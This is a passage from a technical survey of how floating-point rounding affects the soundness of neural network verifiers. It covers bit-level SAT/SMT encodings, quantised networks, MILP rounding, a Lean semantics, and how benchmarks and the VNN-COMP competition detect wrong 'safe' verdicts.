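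A neural network sums products of weights and activations. If both are signed 8-bit integers, each product is at most $2^{14}$ in magnitude, so binary32 can add 1,024 of them exactly in any order. The network must then round each neuron's result back to 8 bits in a fixed way. This is a concrete version of the quantisation that Jia and Rinard proposed, and it makes the summation order irrelevant for direct convolution and matrix multiplication. Winograd's algorithm would need a separate check because its intermediate values can be larger or fractional.

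*TAO* allows the result of an operation to differ between machines within limits based on proven rounding bounds and on errors measured in practice. The measured limits are tighter than the proven ones and useful for detecting a falsified or faulty computation, but they can't support a safety proof because an untested input may have a larger error.

Szász has also announced two verifiers designed for unknown orders, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to slides dated February 2026, they use an algorithm that handles the non-associativity of floating-point addition, and they are the only verifiers that can bound the outputs of the networks with detectors. Szász wrote then that the work was being prepared for publication, but no paper on either verifier seems to have appeared since. Without one, readers can't compare their bounds with $\gamma_n$ or tell which environments they cover.

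## Deciding the floating-point program bit by bit

A verifier that only bounds the rounding error can't decide a property whose margin is smaller than the bound. It can avoid this limit by reasoning about the exact results the machine computes. A program whose execution is fixed has finitely many possible inputs, so whether any of them produces a forbidden output is decidable in principle, but there are usually too many to try. The verifier can instead write the deployed program as a logical formula and have a solver search for an input that violates the property.

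### Addition and ReLU as logic

A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver also accepts statements about machine arithmetic, which it often translates into a SAT formula by giving every bit its own variable. A binary32 number becomes 32 variables: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand, whose leading 1 is implicit.

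The formula has to reproduce each step of the machine's arithmetic. In the three-digit system from the first section, $1.25 + 2.5$ works like this:

1. **Align.** In binary, 1.25 is 101 with exponent 0, and 2.5 is 101 with exponent 1. Shift the smaller number right by the difference, which gives 10.1.
2. **Add.** $101.0 + 10.1 = 111.1$.
3. **Round.** This is halfway between 111 and 1000, and the tie goes to the even number, 1000.
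4. **Normalise.** The result has four digits, so shift it right by one place and raise the exponent. This leaves 100 with exponent 2, which is 4.

The second step is simple to express. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the bits in position $i$ and $c_i$ is the carry into it, then

$$s_i = a_i \oplus b_i \oplus c_i, \qquad c_{i+1} = (a_i \wedge b_i) \vee (c_i \wedge (a_i \oplus b_i)),$$

where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two". The shifts take more logic, because their distance depends on exponents that are themselves unknown. Subtraction adds a left shift before rounding, since leading digits may cancel.

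ReLU can be encoded with one small formula per bit. If $s$ is the sign bit of the input $a$, then each output bit is $h_i = a_i \wedge \neg s$, which makes every bit zero when $a$ is negative. ReLU is therefore simpler to encode than a weighted sum, whereas in a MILP a weighted sum is a single equation and the ReLUs cause the branching.

The verifier adds constraints requiring the input to be within its limits and the output to be forbidden. If the solver finds a solution, its bits give a counterexample that is representable in floating point. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is safe. Given enough time, a correct solver and a correct translation, the method is sound and complete for the floating-point execution it encodes, however small the margin.

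### The size of the formula

By a rough count, a textbook circuit for binary32 addition has 1,400 logic gates. Multiplication by a known weight needs only about 1,700, because roughly half of the weight's bits are zero and need no gates. Each gate becomes three or four clauses in the SAT formula.

A typical hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons with 50 inputs each. Encoding its 2,500 products and about as many additions takes some 7.5 million gates, or more than 20 million clauses. A MILP describes the same layer with 50 integer variables and about 250 constraints. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 128 neurons would need around 300 million gates.

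The solver also cannot use the shortcuts of real arithmetic. Branch and bound can settle a case containing an enormous number of inputs with a single linear bound, whereas a SAT solver branches on bits and has no built-in rule that a sum of small numbers is small. It would therefore make sense to try an error bound first and use bit-level reasoning only on the instances it leaves undecided.

### Software verifiers on network code

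Software verifiers, which check ordinary programs, already account for machine arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 small C programs. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For each one, the verifier must decide whether the program can reach an error statement. The expected verdict is "safe" for 450 programs and "unsafe" for 462.

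Most of these expected verdicts come from exhaustive testing or from the way the task was built. For the 331 tasks taken from the neural network verification competition, the "safe" labels instead come from verifiers that assume real arithmetic. For the "unsafe" tasks, Manino and colleagues ran the known counterexamples on the C code and dropped 2 of 208 tasks for which no counterexample worked.

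Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 86%. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms. CBMC raised many of its false alarms because it let mathematical functions such as tanh return almost any number. When Manino and colleagues added C code for these functions to the tasks, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, but PeSCo's rose from 10 to 45.

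The tools also made mistakes on ReLU networks, which don't need those functions. One category encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks with weights of −1, 0, 1 and 2, so rounding is very unlikely to be the cause. In this category, CBMC gave 24 false alarms, and PeSCo gave ten "safe" verdicts for networks that have counterexamples. A wrong "safe" verdict is more dangerous than a false alarm because it comes with no reported input that could be checked by running the network.

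ESBMC, the most successful tool without a wrong verdict, solved only 16 of the 96 tasks in this category. Those 16 cover every network with five inputs, the largest of which has 322 parameters, and include four tasks with eight inputs. In another category, where each network has a single input and approximates a polynomial, ESBMC solved 6 of 96 tasks. Exhaustive testing had already settled all 96. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 reinforcement-learning tasks from the neural network competition, and no other tool answered any of them.

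The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of floating-point addition and multiplication to the implementation, so even a correct verdict on a C program applies to the compiled program only if the compiler and processor round every operation as modeled in the verifier.

### Progress since 2018

Manino and colleagues also ran each year's competition version of ESBMC on the 912 tasks:

| Version | Correct | Wrong |
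|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 came from a bug in an unrelated proof technique, which made ESBMC return "safe" far too often. Since about half of the tasks are safe, this also raised the number of correct answers. The developers found the bug only after the first version of the benchmark appeared. Later versions of ESBMC are much more reliable, but the 2026 version solves about as many tasks as the 2018 one.

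The 2026 Competition on Software Verification was the first to include NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Manino and colleagues report that some tools improved, but less than they had after the benchmark's first version entered the competition in 2024. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, list 61 verifiers and 36,402 tasks for C programs. The competition's category for floating-point programs lets tools submit counterexamples for other tools to check, but has no supported format for evidence that a program is correct. The organisers can therefore compare a "safe" verdict in this category with the expected answer, but can't have a separate tool check the reasoning behind it.

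### Integer and fixed-point networks

Bit-level formulas are much smaller if the network uses integers. A fixed-point number is an integer $n$ that stands for $n/2^F$, with the same $F$ for every value of a given type. For example, the type Q4.4 has four bits before the point, including the sign, and four after it, so its values are multiples of $\tfrac1{16}$. There are no exponents to align, and by the same rough count as before, multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the product to a total takes about 300 gates, a tenth of the binary32 figure.

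Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe a layer of such a network in three steps:

$$a = \sum_j w_j z_j + b, \qquad r = \lfloor a \cdot 2^{-F} \rfloor, \qquad h = \max(0, \min(2^N - 1,\, r)).$$

The machine computes the sum exactly, shifts it right, drops the bits shifted out, and then limits the result to the allowed range. An exact sum of $n$ products of $k$-bit numbers needs about $2k + \log_2 n + 1$ bits. For 784 inputs of 8 bits that is 27 bits, so the sum fits in an ordinary 32-bit register and the order of additions doesn't matter.

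The order of addition can matter if the running total saturates, meaning that the machine replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit. With limits of −128 and 127, evaluating $100 + 100 - 100$ from left to right gives $127 - 100 = 27$, while cancelling first gives 100. If the total wraps around instead, both orders give 100, though a final sum outside the range would still be wrong.

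Henzinger and colleagues verified a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. They first used interval analysis to find each neuron's range, then used the ranges to shorten the variables and remove branches of the last step that could never apply. At the smallest distance they tested, their method settled all 99 images, compared with 92 for an earlier encoding. At four times that distance, it settled 54 of 97, compared with one for the earlier encoding. Removing branches helped most. Without it, the total settled over all distances fell from 318 images to 88.

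### How hard the quantised problem is

Reachability is NP-complete for real-number ReLU networks. Henzinger and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard for quantised ones, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The hardness result depends on how the problem is written down, although it has often been taken to mean that quantisation itself makes verification harder.

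The proof encodes logical statements that use "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every $x$ there is a $y$ different from $x$", where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. Since $x$ has two possible values, each number in the network has two bits, one for each value of $x$. A fixed part of the network outputs 01, which lists the two values of $x$. The network's input gives the value of $y$ in each case, and the input 10 works because it differs from 01 in both positions. A bitwise condition on the outputs checks both cases at once.

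With $k$ "for every" variables, each number needs $2^k$ bits. Writing the width $2^k$ in binary takes only $k + 1$ digits, so the problem statement stays short even though the numbers are exponentially long. The proof therefore assumes that the input includes the width, written in binary, and that the specification can compare whole bit strings.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separate the cases:

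| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width given in binary, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given in binary, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given in binary, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

For a network that is already quantised, the size of the stored weights limits the length of a counterexample, and running the network on the counterexample checks it. Deciding whether one exists is therefore in NP. This applies to 8-bit and binary32 networks, so verifying them is in the same complexity class as verifying the real-number network.

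The PSPACE algorithm for fixed-point numbers reads them one bit at a time, starting from the least significant, and stores little more than the carries. General floating-point addition may first need to shift one number by an exponential distance, and the algorithm would have to store all the bits in between. It is unknown whether another method could avoid this. The NP results for a width given in binary assume that quantising the network takes polynomial time, which seems doubtful, since even a weight of $\tfrac13$ then has exponentially many digits.

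Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound verification of quantised networks is feasible with no asymptotic overhead over real-valued solvers. This is encouraging, but an NP-completeness proof does not account for polynomial factors, such as the difference between 250 constraints and 20 million clauses.

### Rounding inside a MILP

MILP solvers can also handle fixed-point networks, although they have no operation for shifting bits. In 2022, Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, expressed a shift by $F$ places with a whole-number variable $r$ and two inequalities:

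$$a \cdot 2^{-F} - \theta \;\le\; r \;\le\; a \cdot 2^{-F}, \qquad 1 - 2^{-F} \le \theta < 1.$$

For example, shifting 55 right by two places gives 13.75 before rounding. With $\theta = 0.75$, the integer $r$ must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it equals 13. In general, the interval contains the rounded-down value but is too short to contain the next integer below it. The minimum and maximum that limit each neuron's value become ordinary MILP constraints. The encoding covers saturation but not wrap-around.

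In exact arithmetic this is sound and complete for the fixed-point network, but Mistry and colleagues solve it with Gurobi, which computes in binary64. They recommend $\theta = 1 - 2^{-2B}$ for $B$-bit numbers. If the shifted value is exactly 13, this rules out $r = 12$ by only $2^{-2B}$, which is below Gurobi's default feasibility tolerance of $10^{-6}$ when $B \geq 10$. The solver could then accept 12 and report a false counterexample. Taking $\theta = 1 - 2^{-F}$ leaves a much wider gap. With either choice, the solver could still miss a genuine solution, so a "safe" verdict still needs a certificate or an exact solver.

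The saturation limits also have to match the machine's. The paper's general formula gives −128 and 127 for 8 bits, but its worked examples use −256 and 255, which require 9 bits.

Mistry and colleagues compared their method with an SMT encoding over bit-vectors, mostly on 8-bit networks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Mean time, MILP | Mean time, bit-vectors | Timeouts, MILP | Timeouts, bit-vectors |
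|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digit classifiers | 300 | 8 to 592 s | none solved | 22 | 300 |
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 500 | 2.7 s | 25.8 s | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 88.9 s | 229.6 s | 40 | 5 |

These are the single-threaded MILP results, and the means exclude timeouts. With eight threads, the MILP solver settled all the digit instances but timed out on 20 ACAS Xu instances. Its running time barely depends on the number of bits, because every variable is a binary64 number.

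The MILP method's advantage over the improved bit-vector encoding of Henzinger and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. On the digit images, the MILP method had a mean time of 5.5 seconds and the bit-vector method 90 seconds, but the median was 5.4 seconds for MILP and 5 for bit-vector. Mistry and colleagues solved all 800 of their instances with MILP and counted 288 timeouts for the older method. Henzinger and colleagues' published percentages imply that only 143 of 655 images went unsolved, so the 288 apparently includes images that Henzinger and colleagues never tried. The two teams also used different computers.

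### What quantisation costs

Quantising a network usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, as Mistry and colleagues note, but it can change whether a property holds. In one of their examples, a small network computes $y = 1 + x_1 - x_2$ for $x_1$ between 2.09375 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0.5 and 1. The smallest output is 2.09375, so the property $y \ge 2.09375$ holds with zero margin. Q4.4 stores numbers in sixteenths, so the lower limit of $x_1$ rounds down from 33.5 sixteenths to 33. The smallest output becomes 2.0625, which violates the property.

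Quantisation can also hide a violation. If every output above 2 is forbidden and the original network outputs 2.03125, rounding down to a multiple of $\tfrac1{16}$ gives 2, which is allowed. A proof about the quantised network therefore doesn't cover the original, and each new format needs its own proof.

The number format also limits how small a perturbation can be tested. Mistry and colleagues wanted to allow pixel changes of 0.05 for one classifier, but the smallest step in Q4.4 is 0.0625, so they had to switch it to Q3.5.

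### A binary32 semantics in Lean

SAT and SMT solvers give automatic verdicts, but the translation from the network to the formula needs its own justification. *TorchLean*, first released in February 2026, instead defines binary32 arithmetic bit by bit in the proof assistant Lean, including subnormals, signed zeros, infinities and NaN. Users can run a network with this definition, called IEEE32Exec, and prove properties of the same network in Lean.

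Reasoning about bits is awkward in a proof, so TorchLean has a second model in which each operation computes a real number and then rounds it. TorchLean proves that the two models agree for the core arithmetic operations and for whole expressions, as long as no overflow, infinity or NaN occurs. Users can therefore bound the rounding error over the real numbers and apply the result to the bit-level execution, if they separately show that all values stay finite. TorchLean also proves that its intervals with directed rounding enclose the exact results.

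These theorems don't extend to the hardware. Lean's fast floating-point type is opaque to Lean's logic, and the GPU routines are external code. TorchLean therefore explicitly assumes that the machine agrees with the model, including in rounding mode and order of addition. Users can test that assumption, but TorchLean doesn't prove it.

Speed is the other obstacle. One stage of a controller-verification workflow took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. On 30 instances from a digit-classifier benchmark, TorchLean's own linear bounds proved 6 safe, while tighter bounds from an external program proved 13 safe. For this test, TorchLean replayed its bounds in Lean's fast floating-point type, so its six verdicts depend on arithmetic outside the bit-level model.

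## How verifiers are tested for wrong verdicts

Few verifiers have a machine-checked proof or produce certificates, so people find most of their errors by testing. Testers can detect a wrong "unsafe" verdict by running the reported counterexample through the network, but they can detect a wrong "safe" verdict only if they find a counterexample or already know of one.

Many verifiers also run an attack before they compute any bounds. If the attack finds a counterexample, the verifier gives the right answer even if its bounds are wrong. The bounds are therefore tested only when the network is unsafe and the attack fails. Tsao and Talbot found the wrong verdicts on SAT-ReLU with the attack stages turned off.

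*DeepGalaxy* (Xie and Zhang, 2022) tests verifiers without known answers by comparing their verdicts on the same problem. If two verifiers return opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong. But this misses any error that the verifiers share. For example, three different solvers gave the same wrong answer on the planted network of Zombori and colleagues.

### Penalties in the annual competition

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, in effect tests verifiers against each other on a large scale. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so a tool loses 150 points for a wrong "safe" verdict only if another tool supplies a counterexample that passes the organisers' check.

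A verifier gets 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", so guessing "safe" raises its expected score if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16. If the other tools expose only half of its errors, up to one in eight of its "safe" verdicts can be wrong before it loses points on average.

Some benchmarks hardly test soundness. In 2025, no tool found a counterexample in any of the 194 instances of NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, so a program that always printed "safe" would have tied for first place. The team that proposed a benchmark of vision transformers removed most instances where an attack could find a counterexample, and warned that the rest might not reveal soundness problems. The CIFAR-100 benchmark includes some unsafe instances by design, about 18% of the total.

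### The 2025 results

While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, as Wu (2025) explains in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of scores. One accepts a counterexample only if it violates the specification exactly when run on the evaluation machine. The other allows a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The table gives the results for the main track:

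| Tool | "Safe" verdicts credited, no tolerance | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 437 |

The incorrect results include "unsafe" verdicts without a valid counterexample. The tolerance only makes more counterexamples valid, so the 433 incorrect results added from one column to the next are all "safe" verdicts that the newly accepted counterexamples contradict. The overall ranking barely changed, with NNV and nnenum swapping fifth and sixth place.

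Most of the 433 verdicts provide little evidence about rounding in verifiers. SobolBox produced 382 of them, all on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. It samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "safe" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV's 19 are all from CIFAR-100, where it returned "safe" for 190 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved only 100. NNV had recently added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the difference. NNV ranked first on this benchmark with no tolerance and last with the tolerance. It still received credit for the other 171 verdicts because nobody had a counterexample to them.

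Without a tolerance, two verifiers could earn points for opposite verdicts on the same instance. Of SafeNLP's 1,080 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 "unsafe" verdicts and SobolBox for 795 "safe" ones, so both earned points on at least 362 instances.

Rounding in the output or the input can make a genuine counterexample fail a strict check. Suppose an input may be at most 0.1 and an attack sets it to that limit. The nearest binary32 number is about $1.5 \cdot 10^{-9}$ above 0.1, so a checker that compares exact values rejects the input.

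However, a tolerance can make a correct "safe" verdict look wrong. For example, the small network satisfies a specification that forbids $y \ge 2 + 5 \cdot 10^{-7}$, because its largest output is 2. But the input (1, 0) produces exactly 2, which counts as a counterexample under a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ because it is only $5 \cdot 10^{-7}$ below the forbidden region. Some of the 433 verdicts may therefore be correct for the specification as written.

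Counts from earlier years are even harder to interpret. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists 403 incorrect results for Marabou, 281 for NeuralSAT, 101 for CORA and 2 for nnenum. But NeuralSAT and CORA had lost points for correct answers in the wrong file format. Marabou had a soundness problem on vision transformers, which the α,β-CROWN team helped find. Gurobi had reported "infeasible" on instances where the teams expected counterexamples, which could have come from numerical error or a mistake in the encoding.

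### The 2026 rules

The July 2026 competition had thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN first, a new tool called Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a stricter check. The organisers run each counterexample on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the output determines what happens next:

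| Output in the reference run | Points for "unsafe" | Does it refute a "safe" verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 10 | Yes |
| Allowed, but within $10^{-4}$ of forbidden | 10 | No |
| Allowed, and further away | −150 | No |

The middle row protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference run, but it also hides most disagreements caused by rounding. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is about 840 times the gap between neighbouring binary32 numbers just above 1. The images that Jia and Rinard used to attack MIPVerify had leads far smaller than this tolerance. If such an image were misclassified on a GPU but not in the reference run, the "safe" verdict it contradicts would still earn full points.

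If the reference run produces a forbidden output, the competition applies no tolerance, and a "safe" verdict loses points even if it is true of the real-number network. This can happen with the property "at least 1" for the neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, if the reference run adds from left to right. Close to the boundary, the competition therefore tests soundness for one particular execution, although most of the tools analyse the real-number network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed reference run can settle such cases independently of the implementation.

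The organisers could settle more of these cases by running the network on the counterexample in exact rational arithmetic and comparing the result with a proven rounding bound.

### Number types in VNN-LIB 2.0

The number types in VNN-LIB 2.0, announced in December 2025, could prevent some of these disputes. Roy and colleagues define a binary32 query as satisfiable when some input made of binary32 numbers meets all the constraints, with comparisons and arithmetic following binary32 rules. An input that binary32 can't represent therefore can't be a counterexample.

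A query can instead use the type `real`, which explicitly permits the solver to treat the network as a function over the real numbers. Whoever writes the query accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues included this option to avoid excluding the many existing solvers that work this way from the standard.

Even a binary32 query doesn't determine the order of additions. VNN-LIB relies on the model format to define what a network means, and ONNX has no formal semantics yet. A working group has been developing formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, with no release date announced as of 2026. VNN-LIB also relies on the model format to assign each network a single function. A single function can describe one fixed execution, but not an environment in which the same input may produce several outputs.

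All benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, though tools could still use the old format.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

If a network is already known to be unsafe, a verifier that calls it safe is wrong, whether or not another tool can find a counterexample. SAT-ReLU provides such test cases by converting logical formulas with known answers into networks, and many of the programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 also have known verdicts.

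In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead hide counterexamples in trained networks. They train each network to misclassify chosen inputs within the allowed distance, but to classify most other inputs correctly and robustly so that attacks don't easily find the planted ones. The verifier then has to rely on its bounds. The tester can also keep the planted inputs secret from the verifier's developers.

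*SoundnessBench* contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The networks include fully connected, convolutional and transformer architectures, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. The benchmark exposed faults in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which Zhou and colleagues describe as bugs, not as rounding errors. One way to check whether rounding caused a wrong verdict is to repeat the same calculation in higher precision or exact fractions. If the verdict is still wrong, rounding alone can't explain it.

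The 2025 competition included a version of the benchmark with 50 instances, all unsafe. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every instance, but its team had proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found 30 and returned "safe" for 12. CORA found none and returned "safe" for 18.

With no tolerance, all 30 of these "safe" verdicts counted as correct, presumably because the submitted counterexamples failed the exact check. NeuralSAT received 420 points and CORA 180, but with the tolerance of $10^{-6}$, their scores fell to −1,500 and −2,700. The rules relied on submitted counterexamples even though the benchmark's designers knew every answer. Kaulen and colleagues say that future competitions may use the known answers directly.

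Other tests start from networks known to be safe. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* constructs networks whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument. These instances can expose false alarms but not false "safe" verdicts. The paper's tests of five verifiers revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug.

A tester can also make an existing problem harder without changing its answer. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, do this with a tool called ReluSplitter, which replaces neurons that are always active or always inactive with undecided ones. For instance, if a neuron's input $a$ always lies between 1 and 3, then

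$$a = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - a),$$

and both ReLUs on the right are undecided. The new network computes the same function in real arithmetic, so a known verdict carries over. In floating point it may round differently, so a verdict for the deployed network carries over only if the margin is large enough.

### What a clean record shows

The 206 unsafe instances in *SoundnessBench* share 26 networks, so they aren't independent. If they were independent random samples, a verifier that called none of them "safe" would have an error rate below about 1.4% on similar problems, with 95% confidence. Because they share networks, the same result is weaker evidence. Soundness also requires more than a low error rate, because it has to hold even for networks that an attacker has designed to mislead the verifier.

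The evidence is weaker still for rounding errors. A test can expose them only if the network's values are large enough, or its margin small enough, for rounding to change the verdict. Most benchmark networks weren't built to meet either condition, and the 2026 rules leave many results near the boundary undecided. For example, α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results in the 2025 competition, but it later gave wrong verdicts on SAT-ReLU with its attacks turned off.

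Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs for their "safe" verdicts. The organisers could then check such a verdict without a counterexample. However, if the proof covered only the real-number network, a reference run could still contradict the verdict.
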